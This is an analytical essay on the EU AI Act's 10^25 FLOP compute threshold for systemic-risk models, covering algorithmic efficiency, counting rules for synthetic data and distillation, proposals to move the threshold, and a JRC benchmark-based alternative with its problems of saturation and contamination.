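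They also assumed the same rate of progress at every scale, without enough data to test whether it holds at 10^25 FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this, because its experiments showed much smaller efficiency gains at small scales than at large ones. At 2023 levels of compute, switching from an older network design to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from dividing compute better between parameters and data. If progress comes in rare jumps, three years might bring one or none, and the rows of the table shouldn't be read as forecasts.

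Among the major developers that Mertens and colleagues studied, the training compute needed to reach a modest level of ability fell about 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025, or roughly sevenfold a year. They set that level at a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. The fall includes gains from better data and other techniques as well as from algorithms.

### Better data and distillation

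A model learns more from some texts than from others. A clear explanation of a proof may teach it more about mathematics than the same number of words from a shopping site, but training on either takes six operations per parameter per token. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) criticises earlier scaling studies for ignoring that different training data can produce different task performance with the same compute.

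Erben and colleagues report that models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They also describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on high-quality synthetic problems. This used about 2% of the model's original training compute and raised its score from 45% to 68%. The gain was narrow in scope, and Erben and colleagues note that small models seem to lack larger models' flexibility across subjects.

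Microsoft's models stand out among more recent ones. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft gets about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers do, compared with 2.3 times for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Part of the reason may be that Microsoft trained its small Phi models on text written to resemble textbooks, but the regression can't separate the effect of good data from that of other advantages or of training material that happens to resemble the test.

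Distillation is another way for a small model to do well. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", sometimes including the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible token. The student's own training run takes little compute, although the teacher needed a great deal of training to produce those outputs. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released small reasoning models that it had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on material from its much larger R1.

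Someone who counts only the student's final run will think it remarkably efficient. For this reason Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated algorithmic progress. Counting the teacher's compute as well would repair the correlation in part, but a single teacher can have many students. (How much of this the law counts is a separate question.)

### GPT-5 and reinforcement learning

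Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pre-training. Developers then train them further, and since 2024 have put much more effort into reinforcement learning at this stage. The model attempts many problems, usually in mathematics or programming, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would.

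GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest case of capability rising while training compute probably fell. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. This is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published the figures. Epoch attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on training a smaller model further after pre-training. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting, a gap about as large as a typical year's progress at the frontier.

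GPT-4.5 disappointed people, but that doesn't mean extra pre-training had stopped working. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes the Epoch analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. Tmychow used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should have gained over GPT-4 from ten times the pre-training compute, and found that it was on or above the trend. The Rosetta Stone figures roughly agree. On the average slope for the Llama families, ten times the compute should add about 0.39 to a model's score, and GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 more than GPT-4, though better algorithms should also have added something in the roughly two years between the releases. OpenAI seems to have found a cheaper way to improve its models rather than reached the limit of pre-training.

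In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought that later training was unlikely to let a model catch up with one pre-trained on orders of magnitude more compute. GPT-5 weakens that expectation but doesn't refute it, because the gap in pre-training compute between the two models may have been much smaller. Their view that pre-training remains the foundation still has support. Erben and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute after pre-training, which is far more than the roughly 1% that Meta used to fine-tune its largest Llama 3 model, but still a minority.

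### Computation when the model answers

A trained model can also do better, with no extra training compute, by using more computation on each question. It can write out its reasoning before it answers, or produce several answers and choose the best. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem on 20% of attempts and a test program can recognise a correct solution. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

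OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, brought into wide use the approach of using more computation when answering, and GPT-5 lets users choose how much it reasons. GPT-5's score of 2.65 was measured at one setting, so part of its lead over GPT-4.5 comes from computation used while answering, which a graph of capability against training compute doesn't show.

Erben and colleagues exclude the computation used to run a model from thresholds for model developers, because they expect downstream companies to be the ones using it. This is reasonable when a firm downloads a model and runs it a hundred times per question, but it fits OpenAI poorly, since OpenAI trains its models to reason at length and runs them itself.

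### Whether compute still identifies the frontier

Even if all this lets developers achieve the same results with less compute, they have generally not used less. Erben and colleagues observe that companies tend to reinvest efficiency gains in larger models, and that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024.

Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that the leading developers also quadruple their compute. After a year, another company can match the old frontier with a third of the original compute. But the leaders now have the equivalent of twelve times their earlier compute, so the new frontier is well ahead. A company with equally good algorithms and a tenth of the leaders' current compute would need about two years to match today's frontier. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, it would need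 about 15 months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives a shorter lag, with frontier capabilities likely to be widely available in less than a year.

On this basis, Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, and advise against using it to track a fixed level of ability. In answer to Hooker, they accept that small models will come to match the large ones of earlier years, but they expect the newest abilities to still appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

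Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would become ineffective if developers kept the same pre-trained models and improved them afterwards with little additional compute. They saw no sign of this in their work, which ended in June 2025. GPT-5, released two months later, was at least a step in that direction, although Epoch considered it an exception and expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

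Efficiency might also improve faster than training compute grows. Erben and colleagues thought compute was still growing faster, but stressed the uncertainty. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published a central estimate of sixfold efficiency gains a year, compared with four- to fivefold growth in compute. Their range of 1 to 50 is too wide to tell which is faster.

At any given date, most of the most capable models are likely to be among those trained with the most compute. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which also compares models with the most advanced ones of the day. It doesn't show that 10^25 FLOP corresponds to a lasting level of ability, and a regulator can't use it to rank two leading models or infer that a model has a particular skill.

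Near the threshold, compute is imprecise even as a way to identify frontier models. Mertens and colleagues measured a 41-fold spread in efficiency, so a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could do as well on MMLU-Pro as one from the same developer and period trained with 10^26. Their compute figures leave out synthetic data and teacher models, which may account for part of the spread. To cover capable models below the threshold, Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to designate a model regardless of its compute, but the Commission needs other evidence of the model's capabilities to use that power.

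## What is counted, where the line lies and which models it catches

Whether a model falls above or below 10^25 FLOP depends partly on which computation its developer must count. This hardly matters for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but a model closer to the threshold can fall on either side of it depending on how its developer made the training data.

### What goes into the total

Recital 111 extends the cumulative total to all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including the generation of synthetic data. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines ask providers to count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes any computation that directly updates the model's parameters. Evaluations don't count, because they only measure what the model can do. Providers can also leave out experiments that only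 taught their staff something, such as research that led to a better training technique. The Commission published the guidelines as a draft and planned to adopt them formally after translation into all EU languages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

In their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues also recommend counting computation by default. Under their test, computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They illustrate the second condition with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training the network on that move took about 10^11. The search counts because it used the network's current state, and leaving it out would miss more than 99%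 of the computation. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar, because the model generates many attempted solutions for each update.

The two sets of rules differ mainly on synthetic data and on models built from other models.

| Does this computation count? | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including rejected samples | Not if other models could reuse the data |
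| Training the teacher model in distillation | No | No |
| Training models that the developer later joins into a mixture of experts | Apparently all of it | Only the largest model's |
| Failed experiments | No | No |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. Erben and colleagues consider generating it closer to compiling a data set than to training, though they acknowledge that Recital 111 lists it among the activities that count towards training compute. The Commission follows the recital. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100.

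Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, selected from ten trillion generated by a 405-billion-parameter model. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the ten trillion took another 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the Commission exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. If the developer put all ten trillion tokens online, it could apparently leave out the compute used to generate them. The legal total would then be 6.3 × 10^24, below the threshold, although the model's capabilities would not have changed.

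*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission of June 2025 in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to stop counting synthetic data. It makes requests about both "first-party" models and platforms that offer other companies' models, so it probably comes from a large company with both businesses or an association representing such companies. It argues that a whole synthetic data set rarely ends up in the final training material, and that developers can't isolate the computation behind the part that does. The final guidelines count everything the developer generated, so developers don't have to isolate that part. But the total then depends on how strictly the developer filters, since the same text might be the best of ten attempts or of a hundred.

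Distillation adds little to the compute counted for a small "student" model. If a teacher with 400 billion active parameters generates two trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion parameters, generating them takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and training the student on them takes 1.2 × 10^23. Together these come to only about a sixth of the threshold, while the teacher's own training might have taken 10^26. Erben and colleagues exclude the teacher's training because they see no reliable way to measure how much it contributed to the student's abilities. That is reasonable, but it leaves out most of the computation behind a distilled model.

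The choice of counting rule can change the total tenfold for a model assembled from other models. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained separately with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. The Commission includes the computation that trained the combined weights, which appears to give 2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count 2 × 10^24, because they doubt that joining existing models creates new abilities. They concede that developers could use their rule to hide computation, although they saw no evidence that this would become common. Erben and colleagues would treat averaging the weights of several models that started from the same base differently, counting the base once and adding the further training of each model.

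The total can also grow after release. The European Commission treats any work the original provider does after the main pre-training run as work on the same model, and expects providers to keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later used another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning would cross the threshold. A provider might object that Recital 111 covers only work done before deployment, and no court has yet ruled on this.

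### Measuring the total

Providers can calculate the total from their hardware use or from the model's size and training data. The Commission accepts any method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be on either side of the threshold.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 published estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring providers to report both figures and using the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If one method gave 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, the mean would be 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold. A large gap between the two figures could also alert the regulator that the provider had left something out. They would let providers skip detailed tracking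 of minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, since the measurements are no more precise than that.

Hardware records include everything that ran on the developer's chips, but they don't show which technique used the computation. A calculation from model size can show this, but it requires details of the architecture and training data that companies usually keep secret. Neither method works well when a developer buys synthetic data generated by another company's closed model, because the developer doesn't know that model's size or the hardware it runs on.

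Training compute is harder for regulators to estimate than for developers. Large training runs typically achieve between 20% and 60% of the chips' peak speed, so someone who knows only how many chips ran and for how long is left with a threefold range of possible totals. Peak speed also depends on the number format, and is typically twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, said it was unclear how the Commission would audit the figures. He also criticised the measure for favouring one kind of technology, and pointed out that FLOP would make little sense for models trained on quantum computers.

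### The 10^23 criterion

The Commission also uses training compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its criterion of 10^23 FLOP is based on Recital 98, which describes models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. To convert this description into an amount of compute, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model with the fewest parameters is above the criterion because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, and the model with the most parameters is below it.

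An April 2025 draft set the criterion at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which did not represent the models the Act should cover.

For this lower criterion, providers count only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters, so they leave out computation used to generate synthetic data. The Commission also allows exceptions above and below the threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it performs only one task. If a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can competently perform an unusually wide range of tasks, it is general-purpose.

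### Companies that modify a model

Many companies train existing models further. Under the one-third rule, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original carries systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the company takes on the full set of duties. For other models, its duties cover only the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes companies that cross this limit as exceptions.

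The limit is a proportion because training on a given amount of new text takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. This makes the limit very high for large models. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company modifying the model would need more compute to reach the limit than the Act's threshold for an entirely new model.

If a company modifying a model doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. If the original model was trained with 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows this can use ten times as much compute before becoming a provider as a company that has to use the fixed limit.

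The Commission expects modifications of this size to change a model's systemic risk in ways its original provider could not have foreseen. Smaller modifications can also make a large difference. Erben and colleagues estimate that the training that turned DeepSeek's base model into the reasoning model R1 took about a quarter as much computation as pre-training. A company that did the same to another company's model would stay below the one-third threshold. According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed in April 2025 that no existing modification used even a third of 10^25 FLOP.

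The lobby-register submission objected to another proposed rule that would have added the compute used for the original model to the compute used for the modification. A small company could have crossed 10^25 by slightly adjusting a model just below the threshold. The submission warned that companies might avoid minor safety improvements for this reason. Under the final guidelines, a company making such a small change doesn't become a provider.

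### Capable models below the line and outdated ones above it

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the threshold. Adding a quarter for the later training that produced R1 gives about 4.1 × 10^24. Compute used to generate synthetic data isn't included and could raise the legal total, but it would have to exceed all the other training compute for R1 to reach the threshold. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which was among the most advanced models in January 2025. If that is right, R1 had high-impact capabilities when it came out, despite falling below the compute threshold.

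Llama 3.1 405B illustrates the opposite error. Its training took nearly 12 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's, yet DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed the other openly available models of the time, including Llama. DeepSeek was describing its own model, but its claims match the large differences in efficiency between developers that Mertens and colleagues found. Newer models have since overtaken Llama 3.1 405B, but the Act still presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. If Meta keeps the model on the EU market, the company has until August 2027 to meet the resulting duties, by which time the model will be three years old.

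Sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, can stay below the threshold especially easily. Because only their active parameters count, they need far more text to reach 10^25 FLOP than dense models of the same total size.

| Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | 208 trillion |
| 37 billion | 45 trillion |
| 49 billion | 34 trillion |
| 405 billion | 4.1 trillion |

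A developer could train a model with 49 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens and stay just below the 10^25 threshold, even if the model had more than a trillion parameters in total. That amount of text is realistic, since Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters measures the computation correctly, but developers choose sparse designs because they perform better for the same computation, so a sparse model just below the threshold will usually be more capable than a dense one trained with the same amount.

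Designation and rebuttal can correct these errors, but both take effort for each model, so the number of models near the threshold matters.

### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Many of the compute figures are estimates, because the largest developers seldom publish theirs. The total in late 2026 is almost certainly higher, because training runs of this size keep getting cheaper.

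Forecasts of the number vary widely. Erben and colleagues used two different curves to extend Epoch's data to August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across these dates, their intervals run from 25 models to 2,007. Epoch's June 2025 count was already above 25. The upper figure is so high mostly because a steep curve grows quickly when it is extended from a few years of data.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, instead projected the total computation developers would use for training, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Their 90% interval for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before. This method is less sensitive to a short series of early data, but it would fail if developers moved much of their computation from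 training to running models, or made a few training runs very large.

These forecasts count models as companies and researchers list them. The legal number could be lower, because the Commission treats a provider's later versions of a model as the same model if they come from the same pre-training run. It could be higher if private synthetic data pushes some models over the threshold without outsiders knowing.

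The AI Office's safety team has 38 members, about one for each model in Epoch's count. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. The news site Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. That figure is not a count of companies above the threshold, and Mondaq connects it with a separate set of requests, about summaries of training content. It still gives some idea of how much material a small team has to read before it evaluates any models.

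### Proposals to move the threshold

Article 51(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to amend the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because larger training runs become affordable, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it because developers can reach the same ability with less computation.

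Erben and colleagues give two further reasons for raising the threshold. Regulators can examine only a limited number of models, and a threshold that covers hundreds would leave them too little staff time for each. Society may also adapt to a given level of AI ability. For instance, if most software companies used AI to find and fix flaws in their own code, a model that helps attackers find the same flaws would do less damage. But adaptation takes time, and a hospital with old computers may still be vulnerable when the threshold rises.

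They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in a 2023 US executive order, because they think 10^25 covers too many models from previous generations that probably don't pose systemic risks. The regulator would then review the threshold twice a year to keep it focused on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. Since training runs take months, they suggest publishing likely future thresholds so that developers can plan.

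A single increase to 10^26 wouldn't achieve this for long. Erben and colleagues report that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only 17 to 20 months of growth. If the Commission had raised the threshold in mid-2025, by early 2027 it would be about as far behind the largest models as before the increase. Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, so that threshold would probably soon cover far more than 20. The proposal therefore depends on the Commission using the reviews to keep raising the threshold.

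Erben and colleagues also discuss linking the threshold directly to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which is close to the intended number. The threshold would adjust without a new decision each time. However, developers wouldn't know in advance where it would be when they finished training, and a leading company could move it for everyone by choosing whether to disclose a very large run.

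The rule also needs a reliable figure for the largest run. Estimates for GPT-4.5 range from a few times 10^26 to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold based on public information could have been anywhere from several times 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission has better information than outsiders because providers have to notify it of their estimates. But it would then be basing a public rule on confidential figures that a company near the threshold could not check.

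The lobby-register submission, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, also proposes raising the threshold to 10^26, and called for the change before the duties began in August 2025. It argues that the current threshold covers less capable models than the legislators intended, an argument Erben and colleagues independently support. The submission favours compute over the amount of training data or investment as a measure, and acknowledges that benchmarks don't yet give enough legal certainty to replace it, but still proposes capability tests as an optional alternative. Providers would presumably choose a capability test only when it took their model out of the stricter rules. The option would therefore correct only the errors that cost companies money, and a model like R1, which is below the compute threshold but did well on tests, would still escape the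 stricter rules.

Hacker wants to set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, which would have covered both DeepSeek-V3 and R1. It would also cover many ordinary models, including the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model above, even without its synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, and would rather rely on designation for dangerous smaller models. They acknowledge that the threshold might have to fall if algorithms began to improve faster than training compute grew, perhaps with a rule based on a model's development date so that the change didn't bring in older models.

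### What the threshold is for

These proposals conflict largely because they assume different purposes. Raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow makes sense if the AI Office wants early warning of new abilities. The office would examine the most advanced models first and learn what to look for in the rest. This approach assumes that new dangers appear first in those models, and that the office acts on what it learns before smaller models acquire the same abilities.

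If the purpose is to ensure that every model with a certain dangerous ability is evaluated, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Hacker's proposal fits this aim better, but if algorithms improve fast enough, the threshold would eventually reach models that a university can afford to train. The regulator would also need to know which level of ability is dangerous, and Erben and colleagues write that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood".

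A third aim is to limit the number of models to what the AI Office can examine, but this has no necessary connection with danger. If 40 models were dangerous and the office could evaluate 15, a threshold that covered only 15 would leave the other 25 without the stricter duties. Those duties require providers to test their own models and report incidents, whether or not the office has time to check. A shortage of staff is therefore a better reason for choosing which models to inspect first than for exempting the others.

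The European Commission's guidelines partly settle whether "high-impact capabilities" means a fixed level of ability. The Commission expects the level to change over time. On that reading, the threshold should rise as the leading models improve, but the Commission has left it at 10^25 FLOP. Hacker counted perhaps four models above that figure in December 2023, and Epoch AI counted more than 30 a year and a half later. A category meant for the most advanced models is therefore growing every year, although no one has decided to expand it.

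## Measuring capability with benchmarks

Article 51(1)(a) offers testing the model itself as an alternative to counting computation. Google asked for performance tests in 2023. Such tests could identify capable models below the compute threshold, like DeepSeek's R1. But someone has to choose the tests, combine the scores and decide what result is high enough.

### The JRC proposal

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) gives a method for doing all three. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published it in October 2025 with five other studies by outside experts, and expects the collection to inform policy under the Act. Like the study by Erben and colleagues in the same collection, the proposal doesn't state the Commission's position.

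The method starts with a set of existing benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues want each one to be widely accepted, to measure general abilities or a skill the others don't cover, and to leave room for better models to score higher. Each should also be public, so that providers can run it themselves, and require at most about $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's work.

The proposed study would use six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes. MATH level 5 is the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test a model as an agent, the first on repairing real software and the second on machine-learning engineering. Running these last two in full may cost too much,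 so the study would use a small part of each.

The worked example in the study uses only the first four benchmarks, which the team ran on 33 models.

### From four scores to one

A model's scores on four tests can be treated as a point in four-dimensional space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in that space along which the models differ most. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, this direction runs from models with low scores on all four tests to models with high scores on all four. A model's position along it can then serve as a single measure of general capability.

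Hobbhahn and colleagues first standardise the scores by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread results doesn't dominate. On GPQA-diamond, for example, the 33 models average about 39% with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so a score of 54% becomes +1. In the standardised data, the first direction accounts for 69% of the variation between models, so a measure based only on it leaves out almost a third. The second direction accounts for 18% and the third for 6%.

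Converted back to ordinary test scores between 0 and 1, the measure is:

score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

M is the score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it vary least. Once the scores are standardised, the four tests have almost equal weights, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro. The study therefore also includes a simpler version, close to a plain average, which is expected to lose very little accuracy.

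Suppose a new model scores 0.75 on MMLU-Pro, 0.55 on GPQA-diamond, 0.60 on MATH level 5 and 0.90 on HumanEval:

1.95 + 1.80 + 1.38 + 1.78 − 5.25 ≈ 1.66

The regulator compares this with the score of a reference model that it considers just capable enough to include. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, so the new model has high-impact capabilities by this test. (With the multipliers rounded as above, GPT-4o itself comes out at 0.98 and would narrowly fail. A regulator would need to publish more decimal places.)

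The table shows six of the 33 models.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 |
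| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.66 |

For two of these models, the test gives the opposite result from the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is below the threshold but scores well above GPT-4o, while Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold but scores below GPT-4o. This is the best argument for testing. DeepSeek's own comparison also ranks DeepSeek-V3 above Llama 3.1 405B.

R1's rank of 31st out of 33 is a mistake, because the model kept running out of its token allowance before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues point this out and call their table illustrative. The table probably contains other errors, since it lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, well above GPT-4o.

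### Where the line goes

PCA ranks the models, but under the study's approach the regulator would decide which count as the most advanced by choosing a reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds. Nine of the 33 models qualify if the reference is GPT-4o. If it is o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, only two do, and the invented model with a score of 1.66 no longer qualifies.

GPT-4o was already a lenient choice when the JRC published the proposal. It scores 0.88 lower than GPT-5, released two months earlier, on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. The frontier rises by about 0.55 a year on that scale, so the gap is about 1.6 years of typical progress. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice by July 2025.

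They recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. The threshold would rise as models improve, so it would fit the relative definition in Article 3(64) more closely than a fixed compute threshold does.

To keep costs down, the study suggests testing in stages, with cut-offs that it calls illustrative:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% doesn't have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
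2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%.
3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks, including the expensive agent tests, and calculates the combined score.

In the study's data, 19 of the 33 models drop out at the first stage. Three more drop out at the second if failing either test is enough to exclude a model. Of the 11 that remain, nine reach GPT-4o's score. In this sample, the stages therefore avoid a lot of testing without changing any result.

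### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether small changes in the data would reorder the models. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they have no relation. Leaving out one of the four benchmarks gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, so 18 to 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models switched order. Leaving out two gave 0.80 to 0.88. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every score gave 0.97. Leaving out models had even less effect. Calculating the weights from only 13 of the 33 models gave 0.98.

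The study concludes that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, although it also calls the checks preliminary. That conclusion is too strong for a legal test. Most pairs in the sample are easy to order because the combined scores range from 3.11 to −3.96, but models near the threshold are difficult to classify. Mistral Large scored 0.05 below GPT-4o, and 1.6 more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap. Those 1.6 points are less than the smallest amount of noise in the study's checks.

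The proposal also acknowledges that it hasn't fully shown what the PCA score means, and it leaves open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51. Researchers also disagree about whether one number is enough to measure capability. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that three analyses of language model scores found one, two and three underlying abilities respectively. It attributes the disagreement mainly to changes over time in the models tested and to benchmark sets that cover too little.

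Another problem is that many benchmarks can't test every type of general-purpose model, while a compute threshold applies to all of them. A video generator can count as a general-purpose model, but it can't answer MMLU-Pro questions or write programs. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies and found that most benchmarks cover text and largely neglect images, audio and video.

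### Saturation

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to full marks that it no longer separates them. The highest possible combined score on the four tests is 2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90, which requires perfect marks on all of them. A model that gets 97% on every test scores 4.60, so a far more capable model could beat it by only 0.30, about the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in the study's data.

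Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the threshold has to be near the top of the scale, where saturated tests work worst. Saturation would hardly matter if the threshold stayed at GPT-4o's level, since every model near the top would be well above it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the three best models scored within one percentage point of its ceiling. They thought that HumanEval might already have saturated by May 2025 and that MMLU-Pro was close to saturation, so even before the study was published, half the tests in their formula might have had to be dropped soon.

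Harder tests can replace easier ones but may not stay useful for long. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, gave scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that September, scored 62.7% in the same basic set-up as Sol and 99.9% in another. A regulator that added the test in an early 2026 review could have found it useless for telling the leading models apart before the next review was due.

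### Test questions in the training data

A model's training data may include a benchmark's questions and answers, usually because the developer copied a website that contained them. Researchers call this contamination. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. The model regularly solved easy problems that the site had added before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

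The most important recent case is SWE-bench Verified, one of the six benchmarks in the JRC proposal. Each of its 500 problems is a real bug in open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on the benchmark, which it had helped create. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description.

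OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some hidden tests, for instance, rejected working fixes because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a skilled programmer who had never seen the answers might score little more than 84%. The best model had reached 80.9%.

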